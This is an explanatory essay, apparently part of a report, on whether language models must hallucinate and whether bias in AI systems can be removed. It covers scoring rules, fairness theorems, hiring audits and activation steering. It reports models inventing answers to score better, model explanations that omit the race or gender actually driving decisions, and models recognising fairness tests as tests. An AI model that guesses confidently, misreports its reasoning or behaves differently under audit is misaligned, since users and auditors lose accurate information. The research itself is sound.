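Cook's argument does not rule out repairs of this kind, because it is about how to explain a single accident. In the hospital example, the invented dose was only one of several things that had to go wrong. But a developer who stopped the model from inventing doses would have prevented that injury and every other one that depends on an invented dose, however badly the hospital organised its checks. The clinician would still have forty summaries to finish, though, and would still miss other errors in them.

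## Whether language models must produce false statements

Several mathematical papers appear to prove that no developer can stop a language model from stating falsehoods. The proofs are sound, but they rest on different assumptions. Under the assumptions closest to how developers build real models, a model can avoid falsehoods by declining to answer. If it couldn't, the hospital would have to plan for invented doses for as long as it used one.

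### An error for every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli proved the broadest result in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). They imagine a world where every question has exactly one correct answer, which a computer could in principle calculate. A model hallucinates in this world if it gets at least one question wrong no matter how many correct examples it has trained on.

The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Every model of the kind now in use, at every stage of its training, can be listed as model 0, model 1, model 2 and so on, and all possible questions can be numbered in the same way. The correct answers can then be chosen so that each model gets at least one wrong. If model 0 answers "red" to question 0, the correct answer is set to "blue"; if model 1 answers "seven" to question 1, it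 is set to "eight", and so on for every model in the list.

A small change gives every model infinitely many errors. The correct answer to each question now differs from the answers of every model with the same number or a lower one, so the correct answer to question 5 differs from the answers of models 0 through 5. Model 3 is then wrong about question 3 and every question after it.

This proves only that every model fails in some possible world, which need not be ours. Xu and colleagues chose the correct answers to contradict the models, and there is no reason to think that correct drug doses follow such a pattern. Their definition also counts "I don't know" as an error unless it happens to be the one correct answer. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) considers systems that may abstain. Such a system can trivially avoid falsehoods by always abstaining, so the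 difficulty is to avoid them while still guaranteeing answers to a large range of questions.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but deny that it explains any practical problem. A model can fail on infinitely many questions and still rarely be asked one of them. For example, a model that fails on every prompt longer than ten million words fails on infinitely many prompts, but hardly anyone will ever type one. Suzuki and colleagues prove that a developer with enough good training data, and some knowledge of how long prompts tend to be, can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as desired. They conclude that when hallucinations cause trouble, the cause is the data or the algorithm.

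That is a fair reply to Xu and colleagues, but it offers developers less than the title suggests. The proof assumes nothing about how language or the truth is organised, so it can't rely on a model working out one answer from others. Developers would presumably need examples of nearly every question people are likely to ask, and nobody has such a collection.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, study what happens when a training set is limited, even if it contains no falsehoods. They focus on arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule, such as whether a woman had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Someone who has not read about that lunch cannot tell whether it happened.

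Suppose a training set contains a million statements about people's lunches, and half of them appear only once. According to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is close to the probability that the next item will be new. About half of all future lunch statements will therefore be missing from the training data. A model that predicts text well must give about half of its probability to lunches that aren't in that data. The data doesn't show which of those lunches took place, and possible lunches vastly outnumber real ones, so roughly half of the model's statements about lunch will be false.

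Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if it produces statements about as often as they occur in real text. This differs from the usual sense of the word, which concerns a model's stated confidence. Under certain assumptions, they show that with 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

*n* is the number of training statements. When *n* is one million, the last term is only 0.007, and the third term is tiny when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. At least about 49% of a perfectly calibrated model's statements about lunches would therefore be false.

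One assumption is that the unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a more general version of the bound is uninformative once the training set is large enough, without a further assumption about how probable the unseen facts are. In controlled simulations, however, Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. They also reduced the rate by deliberately miscalibrating a model. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, halved the rate in some cases.

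The theorem is useful partly because it does not explain some errors. Books and court cases usually appear in many places, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical need for a model to invent references to them. Models do so anyway, and they mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting research that contained non-existent cases.

Kalai and Vempala also find no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict a document it has been given, because a program that can check the output against the document can discard the mistakes. This applies to the hospital's assistant, since the dose is either in the patient's record or not, regardless of how often it appeared in the training data. Theorems about rare facts therefore don't show that the errors in Stanford's summaries are unavoidable.

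### Why writing is harder than judging

NIST attributes confabulation to the way generative models approximate their training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this idea more precise by comparing writing a true statement with judging whether a given statement is true. Judging is easier, and a model that cannot do it will also write falsehoods.

They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this test. If it would write a statement with a probability above a certain threshold, count that as a verdict of "valid", and otherwise as "error". The threshold is 1 divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. The bound is then:

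err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of the test that the model gets wrong. |V| is the number of valid statements, and |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in real text.

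Suppose the only question is the birthday of someone the training data never mention. Ignoring leap years, one answer is valid and 364 are false. The model has no information about the birthday, so it gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date on the test, including the right one. It is correct about the false half of the test and wrong about the valid half, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

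Suppose the model always replies "I don't know", a phrase that never appears in the training text. The model makes no errors. The bound still holds, because δ rises from 0 to 1 and the right-hand side drops slightly below zero. The theorem therefore allows a model that never hallucinates, as long as it predicts text poorly.

Pre-training tends not to produce such a model. If a model gives too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would reduce the −log *p* penalty, so training tends to push δ towards zero. Post-training can optimise for other objectives. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", which have had only pre-training. A program that answered questions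 using a database and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate.

Kalai and colleagues' analysis covers any method that fits a model to the overall distribution of text, not just next-word prediction, so changing the architecture would not remove errors about facts that have no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With correction terms included, their exact bound is about 18% for a perfectly calibrated model and 100 million examples. They also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate close to this limit.

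Other errors come from a model that is badly suited to the task. When asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, spelled out the word and correctly found one. Developers removed this cause of failure by building a better model. Invented references may have a similar cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

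### Scoring that rewards guessing

Post-training may be able to remove hallucinations but has not done so, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model can never raise its score by abstaining. A guess at an unknown birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

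"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its grading instructions could still score "I don't know" below an otherwise fair answer with factual errors. Benchmark scores influence which data, training methods and models developers choose, so this grading can encourage guessing even if nobody trains directly on the tests.

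OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that ranked them by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

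Human preferences can have a similar effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people who rate answers during post-training often prefer confident, fluent ones, which teaches models to sound sure. The paper argues that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination, and that training incentives raise it.

Three of the four researchers who wrote *Why Language Models Hallucinate* worked at OpenAI, and their explanation is convenient for a developer because it puts much of the blame on leaderboards. OpenAI can reward abstention in its own training however leaderboards score it, and the low error rate of GPT-5-thinking-mini suggests that it has. But if a company does this alone, its model may fall in the rankings.

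### Making abstention pay

The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers. The examiner chooses a confidence threshold *t* and awards 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3, which the 2025 paper misprints as 2. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. If the chance is 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. In general, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is greater than *t*.

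School exams have used such penalties for decades. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), by the same researchers, develops a newer suggestion, which is to state the scoring rule in the question. A model can then guess freely when wrong answers carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high. If the rule is hidden, the model has to behave the same way in both cases, and no model's behavior can be best under every penalty unless the model is always right.

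They tried this in February 2026 with four models that were then among the best. First they asked the SimpleQA questions with no scoring rule. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table shows the share of questions each model got right and wrong. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

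| Model | Right, without → with safeguard | Wrong, without → with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

For three of the models, the safeguard removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers. It also removed some right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty the researchers tried.

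Stating the rule also helped without the safeguard. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18. The models adjusted to larger penalties, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have scored higher.

This experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage a useful safeguard, but not that changing the scores would lead developers to train better models. Studies that change the training reward provide more direct evidence. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a model earned a point for a right answer or an admission of uncertainty, and nothing for a wrong answer. After this training, it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

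A model could have maximized that reward by never answering anything. According to the paper, this did not happen because training began with a finished model, and the smallest change that earned the reward was to keep the answers it was confident about. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) instead varied the reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. The hallucination rate therefore depends partly on what developers choose to reward.

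### The cost of holding back

Abstention works well only if a model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that current models are not good enough at this, even when they are well calibrated in the usual sense. A model that assigns the same confidence to every answer can be perfectly calibrated, but that confidence doesn't help decide which answers to withhold.

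They measure this ability with a score called AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 gets 25 of every 100 questions wrong. To reduce its error rate to 5%, it has to withhold 52% of its right answers, leaving 36 of the 75. Published scores on realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. Even at 0.85, the model would lose about 28% of its right answers, and the loss becomes negligible only at around 0.95.

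Yona and colleagues suspect that this weakness may be fundamental, but call this a conjecture. Some of the scores they cite come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old. They also report that longer reasoning often makes models hallucinate more and abstain less. However, OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that the earlier models o1-mini and o1-preview, which spend more time thinking, declined to answer more often than comparable models did. The effect of reasoning may depend on what the developer rewarded.

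They themselves propose that models express doubt in words instead of choosing between a confident answer and silence. They don't count a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model marks it as a guess, because the model has not presented it as true. This could keep many of the right answers that strict abstention would lose. But the hedge has to match the model's actual uncertainty about each answer, since a warning on every sentence doesn't help the reader judge which answers to doubt. The reader also has to notice the hedge, and a clinician with forty summaries to finish might well copy a dose without the "possibly" in front of it.

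### Error rates in 2026

Developers report some of their own results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 12.1% of the questions on a multilingual factual test wrongly, the lowest share among the models compared, and replied "Unsure" to 55.2%. In June 2026, Anthropic described hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6.

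Progress has not been steady. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 The System Card*, the publicly available Fable 5.1 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, with added filters, so the result probably applies to it too.

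Anthropic's earlier system card for Claude Opus 4.6 used a net score that adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer. If the Mythos figure works the same way, the extra answers were wrong slightly more often than right. If each wrong answer lost three points instead, the change would look much worse. When a newer version of a model abstains less than its predecessor, the likely reason is a training choice, since the developer had already shown that it could get the model to abstain more.

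Live in the Future reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set a record in April 2026 with 57% accuracy on AA-Omniscience, an independent knowledge test from the company Artificial Analysis, but had a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model did not answer correctly, so the model gave wrong answers on about 37% of the whole test and declined to answer about 6%. The article calls this outcome "structurally inevitable" and credits Kalai and colleagues with explaining why, but they argue nearly the opposite, that hallucination results from incentives and is not an inherent defect.

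Test designers choose hard questions, so none of these figures is the error rate in ordinary conversation. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a grading program may mark a valid answer wrong because its wording is not on the accepted list, so a failed question does not by itself establish a hallucination.

A model could do well on SimpleQA and still write poor clinical notes. The AI scribes that Fox and colleagues tested worked from the whole consultation and did not have to remember rare facts, yet many of their notes contained errors. The fined lawyers show that invented cases can get past professionals and into court, but one incident cannot establish how often this happens.

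### Looking the answer up

Retrieval means giving a model relevant documents, or letting it search for them, before it answers. Several studies have found that retrieval reduces hallucinations, and the theory offers some support for it. Kalai and Vempala note that consulting a database can help even if it contains nothing beyond the training data, because a model may not reliably reproduce everything it was trained on.

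Search does not remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing useful, ordinary scoring still rewards an invented answer over an admission of failure. Search also doesn't help a model that miscounts letters or misreads a document it was given. Yona and colleagues add that a model needs some awareness of its own uncertainty to decide when to search and whether to trust the results over what it already learned.

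Retrieval helps the hospital mainly because software can check a dose against the record, even if the model's confidence is useless. A claim that a model generates from its training alone comes with no document to check it against.

### What a framework could require

The evidence supports neither the claim that all hallucinations are permanent nor the claim that a simple change in scoring would end them. A model cannot find the answers to some questions, but it does not have to answer them. A model trained only to predict text will state falsehoods about rare facts, and cleaner data will not prevent this. How often a finished model does so depends heavily on what its developer rewards. A developer who wants very few false statements may always have to accept a model that withholds many true ones.

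A risk management framework could therefore help by requiring evaluations that score abstentions and errors differently. At present, a rule based only on accuracy might favor models that make more errors. If providers met the accuracy duty in Article 15 of the EU's AI Act by reporting only the share of right answers, o4-mini would look better than GPT-5-thinking-mini. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −201 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −56. The newer model scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 4% of the credit for a right one.

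The requirement could be fairly simple. A vendor would report how often its system answered correctly, answered wrongly and abstained on the same questions, at several stated penalties for wrong answers. An auditor could check whether the system abstained more as the penalty rose. The hospital would choose the penalty that matched its risk tolerance. If it wanted the assistant to answer only when at least 95% confident, the penalty would be 19. Kalai and colleagues point out that the right penalty depends on the use, so it is hard to choose one for a general leaderboard. A hospital has to make that kind of decision anyway when it sets its risk tolerance.

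The framework would also need to set a minimum share of questions the system must answer, or a vendor could pass by having it abstain on everything. Some tests should not state the penalty, because clinicians rarely tell an assistant how sure it needs to be.

This would work best for short questions with a single answer, such as the dose of a particular drug. A summary contains dozens of claims, and a model can leave out a doubtful one without saying so. A test that counted this omission as a harmless abstention would reward the assistant for dropping a drug from the patient's list. To apply this kind of scoring to summaries, a framework's drafters would first have to decide which facts a summary must contain, and require the assistant to say when it could not find one.

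## Whether bias can be removed or only traded off

Measuring the assistant more carefully cannot settle which facts a summary must contain. It cannot settle some questions about bias either, because people disagree about what equal treatment means and some reasonable definitions cannot all be satisfied at once. But other biases come from ordinary mistakes, and developers have corrected some of them. Which kind an organisation faces depends largely on where the bias enters the system.

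### Where bias enters

Suppose a hospital uses software to choose patients for extra nursing. Inequality outside the hospital can affect whom it selects. If poverty makes one group sicker, accurate software will select more of its members, but if poverty also keeps them from seeing a doctor, their records will make them look healthier than they are. Sampling can add a separate bias, since software that learned from only a few patients in some group will probably predict their needs badly. The developer also has to choose a target, the quantity the model learns to predict, and a convenient target may suit one group better than another. Training can make the model favour a group without anyone intending it. Staff may also follow the software's advice for some patients and override it for others, as some judges did when they detained defendants whose risk scores supported release.

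Deleting a sensitive column from the data rarely separates these sources. In an essay that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus describe a parole algorithm that ignores ethnicity but still uses the number of previous offences, which may reflect biased policing. They recommend drawing a causal model, a diagram whose arrows show which facts influence which others. Different causal models can produce identical data, so the developer can't draw the diagram from the data alone and also needs experiments and people who know the field.

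### Why fairness measures conflict

The best-known dispute about fairness measures concerns COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups, because similar shares of high-risk defendants went on to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings were correct and that Northpointe's finding made ProPublica's almost unavoidable.

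Her argument uses four quantities, each calculated separately for each group. The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group who reoffend. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people flagged as high-risk who do reoffend. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders the tool fails to flag, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders it flags wrongly. They are related by:

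FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting people. In a group of *N*, *Np* reoffend and the tool correctly flags *Np*(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

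In a hypothetical example, a tool predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%. In both groups, 80% of the people it flags reoffend (PPV = 0.8), and it misses 20% of reoffenders (FNR = 0.2).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
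| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The tool is equally trustworthy for both groups by two measures, but it wrongly flags non-reoffenders in group A four times as often as those in group B. If a high-risk rating added a year to a sentence, people in group A who would not have reoffended would serve an extra 2.4 months on average, compared with 0.6 months in group B. If the rating led to a place in a support programme instead, the same imbalance would favour group A.

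A developer can equalise the false positive rates only by giving up something else. To lower group A's rate to 5% while keeping 80% of its flags correct, the tool would have to miss 80% of group A's reoffenders. Making the tool worse for group B is easier. If it wrongly flagged 160 people in group B instead of 40, both groups would have a false positive rate of 20%, but nobody in group A would be better off, and only half of the flags in group B would be correct.

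The COMPAS data covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If positive predictive value and the false negative rate were equal across the two groups, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was higher, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders. Chouldechova also found a large imbalance at a higher threshold for high risk than the one ProPublica used, which critics had said was too low.

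In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They set three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people who score 30% reoffend. Reoffenders must have the same average score in both groups, and so must non-reoffenders.

A little algebra shows why these conditions conflict. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *y* the average score of its reoffenders, and *x* the average score of everyone else in the group. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal its base rate, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, which rearranges to *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*). Two groups with different base rates can have the same *x* and *y* only if *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which means the score must predict perfectly, giving every reoffender a 1 and everyone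 else a 0.

The conflict therefore disappears only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. (A simple flag could also avoid it by never flagging anyone wrongly, but calibration rules this out because it also covers the people who aren't flagged.) The theorem applies to human judgement as much as to software, so a court can't escape the conflict by going back to judges' estimates. A better predictor reduces the harm. If PPV rose to 0.95 and FNR fell to 0.05, the false positive rates in the example would be 5% and 1.25%. The ratio would still be four to one, but far fewer people would be wrongly flagged.

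The theorem sets an inherent limit in the strict sense, but it takes the base rates as given. Data on "reoffending" usually record new arrests, so uneven policing can exaggerate the difference in base rates between groups. Developers still need to check whether the tool predicts what it is meant to predict.

### A bias that came from the target

A widely used US health algorithm predicted the wrong thing, and changing its target removed most of the measured bias. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the algorithm, which selects patients for extra care such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. They had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Unusually for outside researchers, they also had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the quantity it was built to predict.

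The hospital automatically selected patients whose risk scores were above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the last patients selected from each group were equally sick. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

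The software did not use race to predict each patient's costs for the following year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and discrimination kept Black patients from getting as much care. Using predicted cost to measure need therefore understated Black patients' needs relative to white patients', even though an auditor who compared predicted costs with actual ones would have found almost nothing wrong.

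To test this explanation, they trained three new models in the same way on the same data and changed only the target. The table describes the top 3% of patients according to each model.

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
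| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. It also found more of the sick patients but fewer of the expensive ones. A hospital that wants to save money might reasonably object, so someone still has to decide what the programme is for. If its purpose is to help the sickest patients, predicting illness improves both fairness and accuracy.

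The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. With a target that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This was a trial on existing data, and the researchers only hoped that a future version of the product would include the change. The new target may also retain some of the bias, since patients who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses.

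Human review had corrected little of the bias. The hospital asked doctors to consider patients whose scores were above the 55th percentile, and 19.2% of those who enrolled were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health had been chosen from the same score bands.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act includes a duty to state assumptions about what the data measure, which could help catch a mistake like this before release. A developer who had to write down that cost stands for need would at least have given an auditor a claim to test.

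### Names, disabilities and dialects

Pre-training and post-training both shape a language model that screens job applications, so it has no single training target that a developer could replace to reduce bias. Researchers therefore look for bias mainly from the outside, by giving the model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the largest of these audits, tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs each, using real US job postings. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced applicants with typically white names 2.12 percentage points more often, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap that an earlier field experiment found among large US employers. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names, and several favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or gender. The evidence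 for a reversal relies on just one old model, but it suggests that racial bias in hiring is not a fixed property of models that learn from human text.

Newer audits have mostly found little bias of this kind. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models. They found no statistically significant difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons between groups after correcting for the number of tests. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, also found little or no bias in four models, whether the names signalled race, ethnicity or Indian caste.

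The form of the question can matter as much as the candidate's name. In Vohra and Ravikiran's ranking test, the candidate listed first gained about a tenth of a place, at least as much as any group gained or lost. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that models forced to choose between two equivalent résumés mostly chose whichever came first. As a result, some groups were selected at only 0.39 times the rate of the comparison group, far below the 0.8 that US employment regulators use as a rule of thumb. The disparity vanished when the models could declare a tie, so an auditor who used only the forced choice would have reported severe discrimination that wasn't there.

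An audit can also miss real bias, because a model may respond differently to an obvious test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what an undisguised comparison was for, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias. The share fell to 2% when they hid the comparison among résumés of varying quality. They still found no significant bias in the disguised version, but for lending and triage the test was not sensitive enough to rule out a small bias.

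In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models across 177 occupations. They stated each candidate's characteristics outright, since names don't reveal disability. Post-trained models chose women 13% more often than equally qualified men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. Human employers in earlier experiments showed a larger disability gap, giving disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses.

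Wang and colleagues attribute much of this to post-training. They compared ten models with their pre-trained versions and found that post-training increased the advantages of women and Black candidates about fivefold and more than doubled the disability penalty. However, the pre-trained models also hardly responded to qualifications, so they may have shown little bias only because they were poor at the task. In the safety training data of one open model, Olmo 3, passages advocating equality were 40% rarer for disabled people than for racial groups. This imbalance is a plausible cause, but confirming it would require retraining the model on more balanced data.

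Age may be another overlooked source of bias. The regressions in *Monocultural Biases* (2026) show a significant penalty for applicants over 40 in five of ten pre-trained models and a significant advantage in none.

The most consistent bias in the recent evidence concerns dialect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) compared how 19 models rated texts in African American English and standard American English. All 19 rated the African American English texts as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated and less hireable, and the difference in hireability was significant for 14 models. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American English makes up less than 0.2% of the documents in major training datasets, and the reward models that score answers during post-training often give mainstream English higher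 scores. A developer could work on both causes.

Developers may have reduced the bias that auditors usually test for and left similar biases in place. That would explain why dialect still matters so much when names now matter so little, though nobody has shown this directly. The dialect studies measure ratings and stereotypes rather than employers' final decisions, which might differ.

### Instructions and changes inside the model

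The easiest way for an employer to respond to bias in a hiring model is to tell the model to ignore race and gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions, which almost eliminated bias in the simple tests that earlier researchers had used. But when they added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Mistral Small's gap grew from 2% to 11% with the same instructions in place.

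The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. The researchers examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, and none of the explanations mentioned either. Removing names would not have been enough to prevent the bias, because the models also responded to membership in a historically Black college's alumni group.

Karvonen and Marks then changed the models' internal calculations. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in space. The researchers averaged the activations for inputs about Black people and for inputs about white people, and the line between the two averages gave them a "race direction". While the model was reading a résumé, they moved every activation to the midpoint along that direction:

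*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v* is the original activation, *u* is the race direction with length 1, *v*·*u* is the activation's position along *u*, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If those averages were 2 and 6, *b* would be 4. Applicants at 5.5 and 2.3 would both move to 4, and the parts of their activations at right angles to *u* would stay the same. The researchers made a corresponding change for gender.

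This reduced the gap to below 2.5% in every setting they tried, and usually to below 1%. It also worked on the résumés with college affiliations, even though the race direction came from a separate set of invented examples. Most models lost little general ability. Scores on a standard knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

Later results are mixed. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) found that a correction learned on one dataset usually reduced racial bias on another. The correction acted mainly on the direct effect of race and did much less about features correlated with race. In *Fair on the Surface?* (2026), removing the gender direction from models that recommended books and films made their recommendations for men and women less alike. The method seems promising for hiring, but an organisation would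 have to retest it for each use.

An employer that rents a model over the internet usually can't change its activations, so it would depend on the vendor to correct bias and to decide how much of the model's ability to give up in exchange. *DSO* (2025) describes a method with a setting for the strength of the correction, which makes this choice explicit.

A model with fair outputs may still have internal representations that can produce biased decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in racially associated names, and found no bias in the decisions. But when they amplified the difference between the two groups' activations and added it back at sensitive layers, nearly all the targeted decisions reversed.

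The researchers conclude that auditors should examine a model's internal representations as well as its outputs. This conclusion is slightly too strong as a reason to distrust an ordinary decision, because they multiplied the average difference by as much as 40, which no real applicant's name would do. The findings better support repeating audits after a model is changed, since the researchers also made a model consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 adjustable numbers in a single layer. A bank that adapts an audited model to its own paperwork could therefore undo a developer's correction without noticing.

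Neither the instruction nor the internal change removes a root cause in the strict sense, because the training that produced the bias is unchanged. The internal change comes closer, since it blocks a way for race to influence the decision instead of telling the model not to use race.

### What an audit can settle

An audit can find unrepresentative samples, a badly chosen target and differences in how a model treats otherwise identical applicants, if the auditor measures the right thing. For the health algorithm, that meant comparing scores with illness. For a hiring model, it probably means using the employer's real prompts and several question formats, and testing for dialect, age and disability as well as names. The auditor can also test the audit by planting disparities of known size in the data and checking whether it finds them. Vohra and Ravikiran did this and reliably recovered the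 larger disparities but not the smallest. A hospital can test its clinicians in a similar way, by planting errors in practice summaries.

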